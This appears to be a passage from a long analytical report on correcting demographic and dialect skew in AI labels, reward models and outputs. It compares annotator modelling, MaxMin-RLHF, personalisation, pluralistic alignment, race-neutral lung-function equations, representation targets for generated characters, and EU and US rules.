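Researchers have tried to correct the skew by modelling individual annotators. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews more than 110 works on such methods. Older methods assume that each item has one true label and estimate how often each annotator gets it wrong. Others give each annotator a separate output on a shared neural network. Newer ones represent each annotator by a list of numbers that the network combines with the text, which is more practical when thousands of people have each labelled a few items.

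On HateXplain, Muhumuza and colleagues tried a separate output for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts. They classified each new post by averaging the 106 outputs.

| Measure | Trained on majority labels | Separate outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when annotators agreed | 80.1% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy when the dispute was only between "hate speech" and "offensive" | 59.5% | 55.3% |
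| Confidence in wrong answers to those borderline posts | 71.0% | 49.5% |

The more elaborate model was meant to narrow the gap between agreed and disputed posts, but the gap widened from 22 to 28 points. However, it assigned lower confidence to its wrong answers.

But averaging the outputs is another vote, and the test again counted only the majority's label as correct. With either method, the prediction matched an outvoted annotator on about 30% of the disputed posts. A better test of whether the outputs had learned individual views would compare each one with its own annotator's labels on new posts.

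Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets a developer choose who should be on a jury instead of averaging ratings. The model then predicts each juror's vote. The blog sentence about the brother who "be working late" got a 4 and a 5 from the two speakers of African American English and 1, 1 and 2 from the others, so the middle rating was 2. If a developer puts three speakers of the dialect on a jury of five, and the predicted ratings follow the same pattern, the middle rating will be at least 4.

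To predict jurors' votes, the model needs data on its annotators' race, politics, religion and other traits. HateXplain doesn't include this data, so Muhumuza and colleagues couldn't test the method. The model may also predict votes from stereotypes. Xu and Jurgens warn that a group's tendencies don't reliably predict what one member will say, and that adding demographic details to a model may improve it only slightly.

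*Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) groups annotators by how they label, so it doesn't need demographic data. It measures how much more often each pair of annotators agrees than chance would produce, then sorts people who agree into three or five clusters. The majority in each cluster supplies a label, and the model learns to predict all the clusters' labels at once.

The study covers 40 datasets, mostly in African languages, but clustering applied to only 15 because the others had no more annotators than clusters. On all 15, a model with a separate output for each cluster scored higher than one trained on majority labels. On 11, it also scored higher than a similar model with a separate output for each annotator.

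Three of the gains are over baselines that seem to have learned nothing, so they are weak evidence that clustering helps. On sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin, the score rose from 23.5 to 62.5 out of 100, but a model that always answered "negative", the most common label, would score 23.7. The baselines for Mozambican Portuguese (26.5) and English hate speech (47.4) are also almost exactly what a model would score by always giving the most common label. On the other 12 datasets, the median gain was 3.7 points.

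Belay and colleagues also combined the clusters' predictions by majority vote and scored the result against majority labels. The study therefore shows that clustering can help a model predict the majority's label, but not that clustering preserves the minority's view.

### Rewards for more than one group

A single reward model has the same problem as a single label. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) shows that when two groups have different preferences, a preference model shared by both fits the minority worse as the majority grows.

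Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the worst-group idea to preference training. They begin with several reward models, assign each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices, and retrain each reward model on its own annotators. They repeat this until nobody changes group. Then they train the language model π to achieve

max over π of [ min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

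Each round of training finds the group whose reward model gives the current outputs the lowest average score, then moves the language model towards that group's preferences.

In the first experiment, 80% of simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. With one reward model, GPT-2 learned to write positive reviews that were too long. With the new method, its reviews were positive and short. This is a good result, but the case was easy because a single review can satisfy both groups.

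They then had GPT-4 simulate 60 users split between two sets of tastes. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted their choices 67% and 70% of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second by two to one, accuracy for the second fell to 49%, and at ten to one it fell to 42%, worse than guessing. These groups can't have disagreed about every pair either, because the two accuracies would then have added up to 100%, and with equal numbers they added up to 137%.

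Language models trained with the max-min method beat the original model for both groups in all three pairs of tastes, winning 54 to 60% of comparisons. The minority's win rate was 10 to 15 points higher than with a single reward model trained with the majority outnumbering the minority ten to one. But the max-min models had learned from equal numbers of each group, so the fair comparison is with a single reward model trained on equal numbers. Compared with that model, the max-min method raised the minority's win rate by only 2 to 8 points. This difference could be chance, because with 50 test requests each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

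A more basic problem is deciding which group is worst off. Reward models' scores have no fixed zero, so unless developers first put them on a common scale, a group may score lowest only because its reward model has a lower baseline. *MPO* (2025) adds that max-min training can be unstable, and that it takes a lot of computation because it needs several reward models.

Developers can go further and learn a reward for each person. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways to do this. In one dataset with eight simulated users, one user agreed with the majority vote only 33% of the time. An ordinary reward model failed for this user, but a separate reward model for each user worked well. The method with the best average accuracy, which pools what it learns from different users, only partly captured this user's preferences. Pooling can therefore serve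 a minority less well, even in a system designed for individuals.

Personalising helped most in the two synthetic datasets, where the users never contradict themselves. The only dataset of real people's choices came from five annotators who rated summaries and agreed with the majority 81 to 87% of the time. Personalising made little difference there, as one would expect when people mostly agree. Fine-tuning a reward model on individuals' preferences also lowered its scores on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%.

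In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. Gârbacea accepts that it could create filter bubbles, lock in people's values or make manipulation easier, and proposes the same safety limits for everyone. Dong and colleagues' result suggests that developers would have to enforce such limits actively, because training a model on someone's tastes can accidentally weaken those limits.

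Recruiting annotators from many backgrounds may not be enough for any of these methods. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) shows mathematically that the differences between users that matter are those that would change the model's recommendation. For example, annotators from ten countries who all like short answers provide no information about people who like long ones.

### Offering annotators a wider choice

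In the Community Alignment project, Zhang and colleagues showed annotators more varied answers by asking a model for four answers at once instead of drawing each one independently. They used the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values."

On average across the models, the share of sets with at least one answer expressing traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, which still left 40% with none. For survival values, the share rose from 30% to 53%. The instruction named neither kind of value, so the models could evidently express these values but usually didn't by default.

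The researchers then tested whether the extra variety helps a model learn. They took requests from the PRISM dataset and had GPT-4o choose the answers that best expressed a given value. Fine-tuned models expressed that value hardly more often than the originals when the answers were drawn independently, winning close to half of comparisons, but won about 70 to 90% when the answers were varied. Varied answers from one model worked better than independent answers from 21 models.

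GPT-4o also judged the final comparison, which is reasonable for comparing two ways of collecting answers but doesn't show that people would prefer the results. The experiment also didn't produce a model that suits several populations at once, because each fine-tuned model learned a single value.

To record real preferences, the project collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries, 66% of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 requests, so other researchers can study how people disagree about the same answers. The method still depends on which differences a model produces when prompted for diverse values. For example, it may write four memos that express different attitudes to work but all use the phrase "several times".

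### Changing the request

Users can try to counter the skew without retraining the model by asking for more than one answer. *Verbalized Sampling* recommends a request such as "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities." The paper's explanation is that a model with a sharpened distribution gives the most typical response to any request, so it answers "tell me a joke" with one very common joke. When the request is for a distribution, the most typical response is a fairly varied list.

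Verbalized sampling asks a model for several answers and the probability of each. In creative writing, it made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly, and raised human ratings by 25.7%. It recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, and more capable models gained more. Users can get more unusual answers by asking only for those below a certain probability, but asking for too many answers at once lowers their quality.

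The method's own developers ran these tests, on models from 2025 or earlier. The model generates the stated probabilities as text, so they may not match how often any population would give each answer. Diverse answers also may not fit the user, because five different jokes could all be written for Americans. The manager in Lagos would get five memos, one of which might keep "severally", and would have to read all five.

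A quicker approach is cultural prompting, which means naming the user's or reader's culture in the request, for example by telling the chatbot that the readers are in Lagos. This supplies the information that a group-conditional standard needs. In the "gotten" example, it would give the model the same kind of information as the school's name.

Results from related tests are not encouraging. Navneet and colleagues' models kept removing regional expressions even when told to preserve them, da Silva and colleagues' models varied their survey answers for the wrong groups, and Elle's reward models hardly adjusted when the request named a group. But none of these tests changed only the country, so they don't show how much naming Lagos would help with a memo.

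A dialect adapter is a more permanent version of the same idea. Developers train a small set of extra parameters on one variety, leaving the original model unchanged, and switch them on when somebody uses that variety. Swain and colleagues' large improvement in speech recognition came from similar lightweight adapters, though these were trained on all the accents together. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 method that generates a separate adapter for each annotator, so having many is feasible.

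Adapters for written dialect are limited by the quality of their training text, and synthetic dialect can exaggerate the gains, as it did in Ziems and colleagues' tests. Using adapters also requires choosing between them, and software that guesses from the text may choose badly.

### What the remedies cost

The methods differ greatly in what developers have to know about people:

| Remedy | Needed for training | Needed when the model is in use |
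|---|---|---|
| Targeted collection, resampling, group DRO | The group each example comes from | Nothing |
| Jury learning | Annotators' demographic details | A choice of jury |
| Clustering annotators, MaxMin-RLHF | Anonymous annotator numbers | Nothing |
| Personalised rewards | Each person's past choices | The user's identity |
| Varied candidates | Nothing | Nothing |
| Several answers with probabilities | Nothing | Somebody to choose one |
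| Cultural prompting | Nothing | The culture of the user or reader |
| Dialect adapters | Text or speech in the dialect | The user's dialect |

Labels such as race or religion are sensitive, and protecting them can weaken the correction. Private training methods usually add random noise and cap how much any one example can change the model. Group DRO instead gives each example from a small group more influence. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) tries to combine the two approaches, because the standard worst-group algorithms are meant for training without privacy limits.

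Other groups can lose more than the averages suggest. In the hair-colour task, blond men were 0.9% of the training photographs. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped both kinds of training early, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 25.0% to 88.3% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.8%. If the worst group was the blond men and the test photographs had the same mix, the model made about six more mistakes on other people for each additional blond man it classified correctly. That trade may be reasonable when a mistake means a lost job, but not when it only means a wrong tag on a photograph.

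Remedies that rely on a named culture or dialect carry a different risk of stereotyped imitation, which Fleisig and colleagues' raters noticed in GPT-4's replies. "My readers are in Lagos" is therefore a safer instruction than "write like a Nigerian", because it tells the chatbot who the audience is without asking it to imitate them.

A remedy can also narrow one gap while widening another. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compared three sizes of Whisper by dividing the worst group's error rate by the best group's. From the smallest to the largest, the ratio between ethnic groups fell from 4.04 to 3.13, but the ratio between accents rose from 3.23 to 5.34, mainly because the largest version inserted extra words into transcripts of Indian speakers. Which group has more errors can also depend on the recordings. The smallest version made slightly more errors on women's voices in one collection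 (18.3% against 17.5%) and far more on men's in another (15.3% against 8.5%). A developer who tested only the first collection might try to help the wrong group.

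## One standard or several: choosing the population a model should answer to

Correcting the deduction for "gotten" was simple in principle, because every school had its own rule for the grader to match. Memos, spoken replies and pictures of doctors come with no such rule, so developers who want to correct a skew in them first have to choose a target.

### Five possible targets

A single shared standard works best for things like exams and safety notices, where people need comparable marks or a text that everyone reads the same way. It also doesn't require people to reveal their group or software to guess it. But a shared standard usually starts as one group's habits, which everyone else then has to learn.

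Developers can instead match the population's actual proportions. If 20% of people would write "severally", the model would write it 20% of the time. This counts every person equally, which is hard to object to in a simulated survey, but the model will rarely produce a small group's answer.

Giving each group equal weight keeps large groups from outweighing small ones. A country with several official languages, for example, may want its speech recogniser to work in all of them, even those with few speakers. It is difficult, though, to decide what counts as a group.

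Putting the worst-served group first makes most sense when the model's output is clearly wrong. Nobody benefits from a garbled transcript, so developers can work on the accent the model transcribes worst without deciding whose English is best. This approach makes less sense for matters of taste, where there may be no common scale for comparing how well groups are served.

The last candidate is the individual user's choice. Gârbacea argues that it respects people's right to define their own values and saves them from repeatedly rewriting their prompts to get what they want. It also allows for disagreement within a group, which the other targets mostly ignore. On one benchmark Gârbacea cites, personalised models did 15 to 30% better than ordinary ones.

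The user's standard isn't always the one that matters, however. The Lagos manager's colleagues have to read the memo, and an exam would be pointless if students could choose how examiners marked it. Many users never change the settings, so developers still have to choose a default.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for one model to serve people who disagree. The first is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable.

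| Kind | Definition | In the Lagos memo |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | The model gives all the reasonable answers | It offers both "severally" and "several times" |
| Steerable | The model faithfully reflects a perspective when asked to | It keeps "severally" if the manager asks for Nigerian English |
| Distributional | The model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | It writes "severally" as often as that population does |

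An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. This definition separates contested questions from questions that have a correct answer, such as whether "severally" *can* mean "several times" in Nigeria.

A model that presents every view within an Overton window gives weak views the same standing as strong ones if the window is badly drawn. This method also needs long answers, so it doesn't suit a memo that can have only one wording. Steering a model towards a broadly defined group can reduce the group's members to a stereotype. A distributional model expresses opinions as often as people hold them, including harmful ones.

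Distributional pluralism also makes the answer to a single request depend on chance. A model would sometimes use "severally" in a manager's message to Chicago and sometimes leave it out of one to Lagos. Sorensen and colleagues recommend the method mainly for simulating or studying populations, and accept that randomness is unwelcome when a model's behaviour has to be tightly controlled. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 argument that alignment should move from distributional to Overton pluralism, and trains a single small model to give several views in one answer.

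Somebody still has to decide who judges what is reasonable, which perspectives users may select, and which population's proportions of views the model should copy. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) lists global users, local communities, experts and historically marginalised groups as candidates for that population. It adds that existing proportions may result from inequality, so copying them can preserve that inequality.

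### Lung tests and the meaning of "normal"

Lung specialists have also argued about whether to use one standard or several, but for a much simpler kind of model. In spirometry, a patient blows as hard as possible into a device that measures the air. One result is FEV1, the volume that comes out in the first second. Researchers fit reference equations to measurements from healthy volunteers to predict a healthy FEV1 from age, sex and height. Doctors commonly treat a result as abnormal if it is in the lowest 5% for comparable healthy people.

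Average lung function test results differ between racial groups, even among people of the same age, sex and height. For many years, some laboratories therefore cut the predicted lung volumes by 10 to 15% for patients of African or Asian ancestry (Hughes, 2024, *Ethnicity corrections in pulmonary function test reports*). In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international research group, published separate equations for several groups to improve accuracy, since a single equation would label too many healthy people in one group abnormal and miss illness in another.

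Suppose healthy volunteers average 4.0 litres in group A and 3.5 litres in group B, with a standard deviation of 0.5 litres in each. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the averages is within the range of the old corrections.

| Equation | Lower limit of normal | Healthy volunteers below it, group A | Healthy volunteers below it, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each group | 3.18 litres for A, 2.68 for B | 5% | 5% |
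| Group A's equation for everyone | 3.18 litres | 5% | 26% |
| Pooled, groups weighted 80/20 | 3.00 litres | 2% | 16% |
| Pooled, groups weighted equally | 2.83 litres | 1% | 9% |

A patient from group B with 2.75 litres is classed as normal under the separate equations and abnormal under all the others. The correct classification depends on why group B's average is lower. The separate equations are right if the cause is a harmless difference in build. If the cause is polluted air or poor nutrition in childhood, those equations treat damage as normal, and the patient goes home without follow-up.

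This second possibility is the basis of the main criticism of race-specific equations. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* calls race a poor proxy for structural racism and the other causes of lower lung function. The trade article *ATS race ethnicity not factors in spirometry interpretation* quotes a member of the American Thoracic Society's expert panel, who similarly argues that adjusting the difference away draws attention from causes that people could change. The volunteers counted as healthy, but their lungs may not have grown as well as they could have.

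In 2023 the society recommended replacing the separate equations with a single one, GLI Global. Its announcement, *ATS publishes official statement on race ethnicity and pulmonary function test interpretation*, puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to keep using race.

GLI Global is a weighted average of the race-specific equations. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* points out that "race-neutral" therefore describes how a doctor selects the equation (without asking about race), not the equation itself. Its designers still had to decide how much weight to give each group. In the invented example, changing the weights from 80/20 to equal cuts the share of healthy people in group B who fall below the limit from 16% to 9%.

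### Who changed category

*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* applied both sets of equations to 8,431 patients. With GLI Global, the race-neutral set, the share of Black patients with restrictive impairment (lungs that seem to hold too little air) rose from 26.8% to 37.5%, while the share of White patients fell from 22.6% to 18.0%. The severity rating went up for 22.8% of Black patients and down for 0.3%. Among White patients, it went up for 0.2% and down for 19.3%.

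*Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* found the same pattern at a safety-net provider, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. For FEV1, 14.7% of Black patients' tests changed from normal to abnormal and none changed the other way. Among White and Hispanic patients, 10.0% and 8.3% of tests changed from abnormal to normal.

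Nobody's lungs had changed, so these figures can't show which equation is better. *From Recommendation to Reality* (Vyas and Levy, 2026) notes that lung function has no gold standard. Researchers can only check which classification better predicts what happens to patients later.

*Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (Vyas, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared changes in FEV1 over time between patients whom the two equations classified differently and patients whom they classified the same way. In Black patients whom the race-neutral equation, GLI Global, moved from normal to abnormal, FEV1 changed much as it did in Black patients whom both equations classified as abnormal. White patients who moved to normal resembled those whom both equations classified as normal. This supports the new classifications, but it comes from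 a single centre, and Vyas also co-wrote the editorial that calls the evidence reassuring. People who return for repeat tests usually have a medical reason, so the result may not hold for healthy people, such as firefighter applicants.

*Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation* (Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which race-neutral equations predicted disease and death at least as well as race-specific ones. That favours the race-neutral equations, which are simpler, but two equations can rank patients almost equally well and still classify different patients as ill.

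### The clinical objections

Wallbanks (2026), in *Reply to Cooper and Stanojevic*, accepts that the history of race adjustment is racist but opposes parts of the change. One biological objection is that people whose ancestors lived nearer the equator tend to have longer limbs relative to the torso, which affects lung volume at a given height. A statistical objection is that pooling different groups widens the range of normal, so the test misses more disease. In the invented example, pooling raises the standard deviation from 0.50 to 0.56 litres. White patients' results can also rise by up to 15% of the predicted value, which could hide early illness.

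The biological objection may be an argument for better measurements rather than for using race. If body proportions matter, a laboratory can measure sitting height. Brems and colleagues asked 66 American pulmonologists to rate alternatives to race-specific equations. The pulmonologists gave a median rating of 4 out of 5 both to the existing race-neutral equations and to a hypothetical equation that included factors like sitting height. They gave a median of 2 to applying the White equation to all patients, which is the real counterpart of using group A's equation for everyone.

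In a survey in early 2024, 64% of the pulmonologists who responded wanted race-neutral equations and 9% wanted race-specific ones alone. Only 29% of those invited replied. Nearly all respondents worked at academic centres, and one was Black.

Cooper and Stanojevic (2026), in *Author Reply*, agree with Wallbanks that clinical decisions based on fixed thresholds need to be reconsidered. They also say that *all* reference equations rest on an outdated idea of health, and that better ones need more diverse volunteers. Wallbanks would ideally avoid group norms by measuring people at their peak, between the ages of 20 and 30, and comparing their later results with that measurement. This is the medical equivalent of setting a standard for each individual, but it doesn't help older people who weren't tested at that age.

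A lower score can help or harm the same person. It can bring a Black veteran disability payments but make a surgeon less willing to remove a Black patient's lung tumour. According to Vyas and Levy, the US Department of Veterans Affairs suspended its switch to GLI Global after studies raised both possibilities. They reply that the payments would be an overdue correction, and that delayed diagnoses under the old equations are a known harm. Putting the worst-served group first therefore identifies the right equation only if one also specifies the decision it is for. Hospitals could use one equation and set separate thresholds for surgery and for benefits.

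The argument was still going on in September 2026. Europa Press' *Un consenso internacional fija los 10 factores que deben registrarse* (2026) reports that 27 experts agreed on ten facts that laboratories must record with every spirometry test, including age, height and smoking. Ethnicity was not one of them. One of the experts said it was left out because it was hard to define and measure consistently around the world, not because it was irrelevant. Wallbanks had warned that disparities will be harder to study if laboratories stop recording race. Hughes' older suggestion, to note a patient's ethnicity in the report without correcting for it, would avoid this problem.

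The lesson for AI developers is to ask what causes a difference before building it into a standard. A grader that held pupils at underfunded schools to a lower standard of argument would repeat the mistake that critics see in the race-specific equations. Accepting "severally" from Nigerian pupils would not repeat it, because their use of the word isn't caused by poor schooling.

### Replies in the user's own dialect

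It helps to separate how well a model interprets a dialect from whether it replies in that dialect. If a user writes "My brother be working late", they mean that he regularly works late. A reply in standard English that discusses his regular hours serves the user well, while a reply full of "ain't" that asks whether he is still at the office tonight misreads the sentence.

The evidence on what speakers want is thin, but it mostly favours restraint in using their dialect. Speakers in the study that Mire and colleagues cite trusted a chatbot less when it used their dialect. Those in *DialectLLM* mostly preferred replies with only some of their dialect's features, though opinions varied between countries.

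Imitating a dialect can read as mockery even when every feature is real. People use dialect features only some of the time, so a reply that uses one at every opportunity resembles a comedian's impression. Models may overuse features this way because much of the African American English in their training data comes from lyrics and marketing. The speaker's identity also matters, because friends use a shared dialect to signal that they belong together, and a company's chatbot has no such membership. Many speakers also switch to a more standard variety at work or with strangers, so a model that copies the style of a user's casual message may not sound the way the user expects an assistant to sound.

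These preferences may be a product of standard language ideology. People who have heard all their lives that their dialect is unprofessional may well want a professional tool to avoid it. Their preference may therefore not be entirely free, but that hardly entitles developers to override it.

A sensible policy would use different standards for different parts of the task. For comprehension, developers should start by improving results for the group the model understands worst, since misunderstanding helps nobody. When editing, a model should keep the user's own expressions unless they are wrong in the user's variety of the language or unsuitable for the reader. For the model's own prose, local spelling with little dialect seems the safest default, and users who want more dialect can ask for it.

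### Who should appear in a picture

An image generator can't stay neutral by leaving out a person's appearance. Zheng and colleagues study the same problem in text, where it is easier to measure. They asked six leading language models to create a character who was a CEO in the United States, 30 times each, and 77 to 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of American chief executives and 49.8% of residents, and an equal split between men and women would be 50%.

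The models overshoot all three figures, so in this case the choice of target affects only the size of the gap. A model that drew women 40% of the time would show too many compared with the first figure and too few compared with the other two.

Zheng and colleagues argue for a target in four steps. First, the evaluator says what the outputs are for. Zheng and colleagues assume an ordinary request for a fictional character in a present-day country, not a simulation of its workforce or a scene from its past. Second, the evaluator decides whose representation counts, and they choose the country's residents. Third, each resident gets equal weight unless somebody can defend a reason for treating some differently. Finally, the evaluator finds data, such as a census, that measures the resulting shares.

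They reject workforce statistics as the default because those figures reflect unequal schooling, hiring and promotion. Race-specific lung equations draw a similar objection, that an accurate measurement of an unequal outcome need not be the standard. Someone who wants to simulate the workforce can still use the statistics. A request for German soldiers in 1943, which Gemini got wrong, should be answered according to the historical record.

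Their third step also rules out an automatic bonus for small groups. Equal shares per category give each member of a small category more weight than each member of a large one. The American census data in the study has eight categories of race and ethnicity, so each would get 12.5% of the characters. Non-Hispanic White people are 57.8% of residents, and Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders are 0.19%, so one Pacific Islander would count as much as about 300 non-Hispanic White people.

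Equal shares also depend on how officials draw the categories. If the census listed six Asian groups instead of one, there would be 13 categories, and the Asian share would rise from 12.5% to 46% without any change in the population.

The strongest objection to proportional shares is that they can make a small group nearly invisible. A generator that matched the census would draw a Pacific Islander about once in 530 pictures, so most users would never see one. Zheng and colleagues oppose giving a group a bonus that nobody has defended, but they allow for a guaranteed minimum if whoever proposes it justifies it and says which groups it covers, how large it is, and whose share shrinks to make room.

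To see how much the target matters, they collected 51,840 texts about people in six jobs and 12 countries. In half of these, they told the models to state each character's gender, race, religion and sexual orientation, without saying which. They measured the distance from the target on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), averaged over race, religion and orientation:

| Model | Distance from residents' shares | Distance from equal shares |
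|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.508 | 0.462 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.554 | 0.486 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.556 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.561 | 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.599 | 0.558 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.606 | 0.536 |

All six models are far from both targets. Chance can't explain the gap, since a model that matched the residents' shares would score at most about 0.03. The averages hide larger effects for particular jobs and countries, where changing the target moved the score by 0.28 to 0.36 on average, sometimes up and sometimes down. An auditor's choice of target could therefore decide whether a model passes or fails on Brazilian nurses.

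The measurements have limits. Models may assign sexual orientations to characters differently when they must state them than when they can leave them out, and all the prompts were in English. Using a country's residents as the standard is also a choice, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. That standard can't be applied to Balestrio's prompt "a person", which names no country. A developer would first have to decide whether to judge the picture against the population of the user's country, the generator's users or the whole world.

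### What the law requires

European Union law comes close to specifying which population a model should answer to. Article 10 of the AI Act requires the data that developers use to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be relevant and "sufficiently representative". The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system is meant to be used, and take account of where and in what setting it will be used. Developers of an essay grader for Irish schools should therefore train it on essays like those Irish pupils write, even if other kinds of writing are more common on the web.

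The article doesn't specify whether "sufficiently" means proportional shares or enough data for each group to get accurate results. These two readings can require very different datasets. The Act allows developers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias.

High-risk uses include marking exams and screening job applicants. Using a general chatbot to edit a memo would not normally count. Under the original Act, these duties applied to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

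US federal law imposes no general duty to use representative training data, and the main federal policy on the subject covers what the government buys. A July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such an ideology, and it cites an AI model that changed the race of historical figures. In December 2025, guidance from the White House budget office told agencies to include these principles in their contracts.

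Neutrality doesn't determine which population a model should match either. A developer could match the American workforce, match the resident population or leave the training data's skew alone and call the result neutral, and a critic could call any of these choices ideological. Recognising that "severally" is correct in Lagos is a matter of fact and should easily satisfy the order. For contested choices, the order's exception for perspectives the user has requested favours steerable models.
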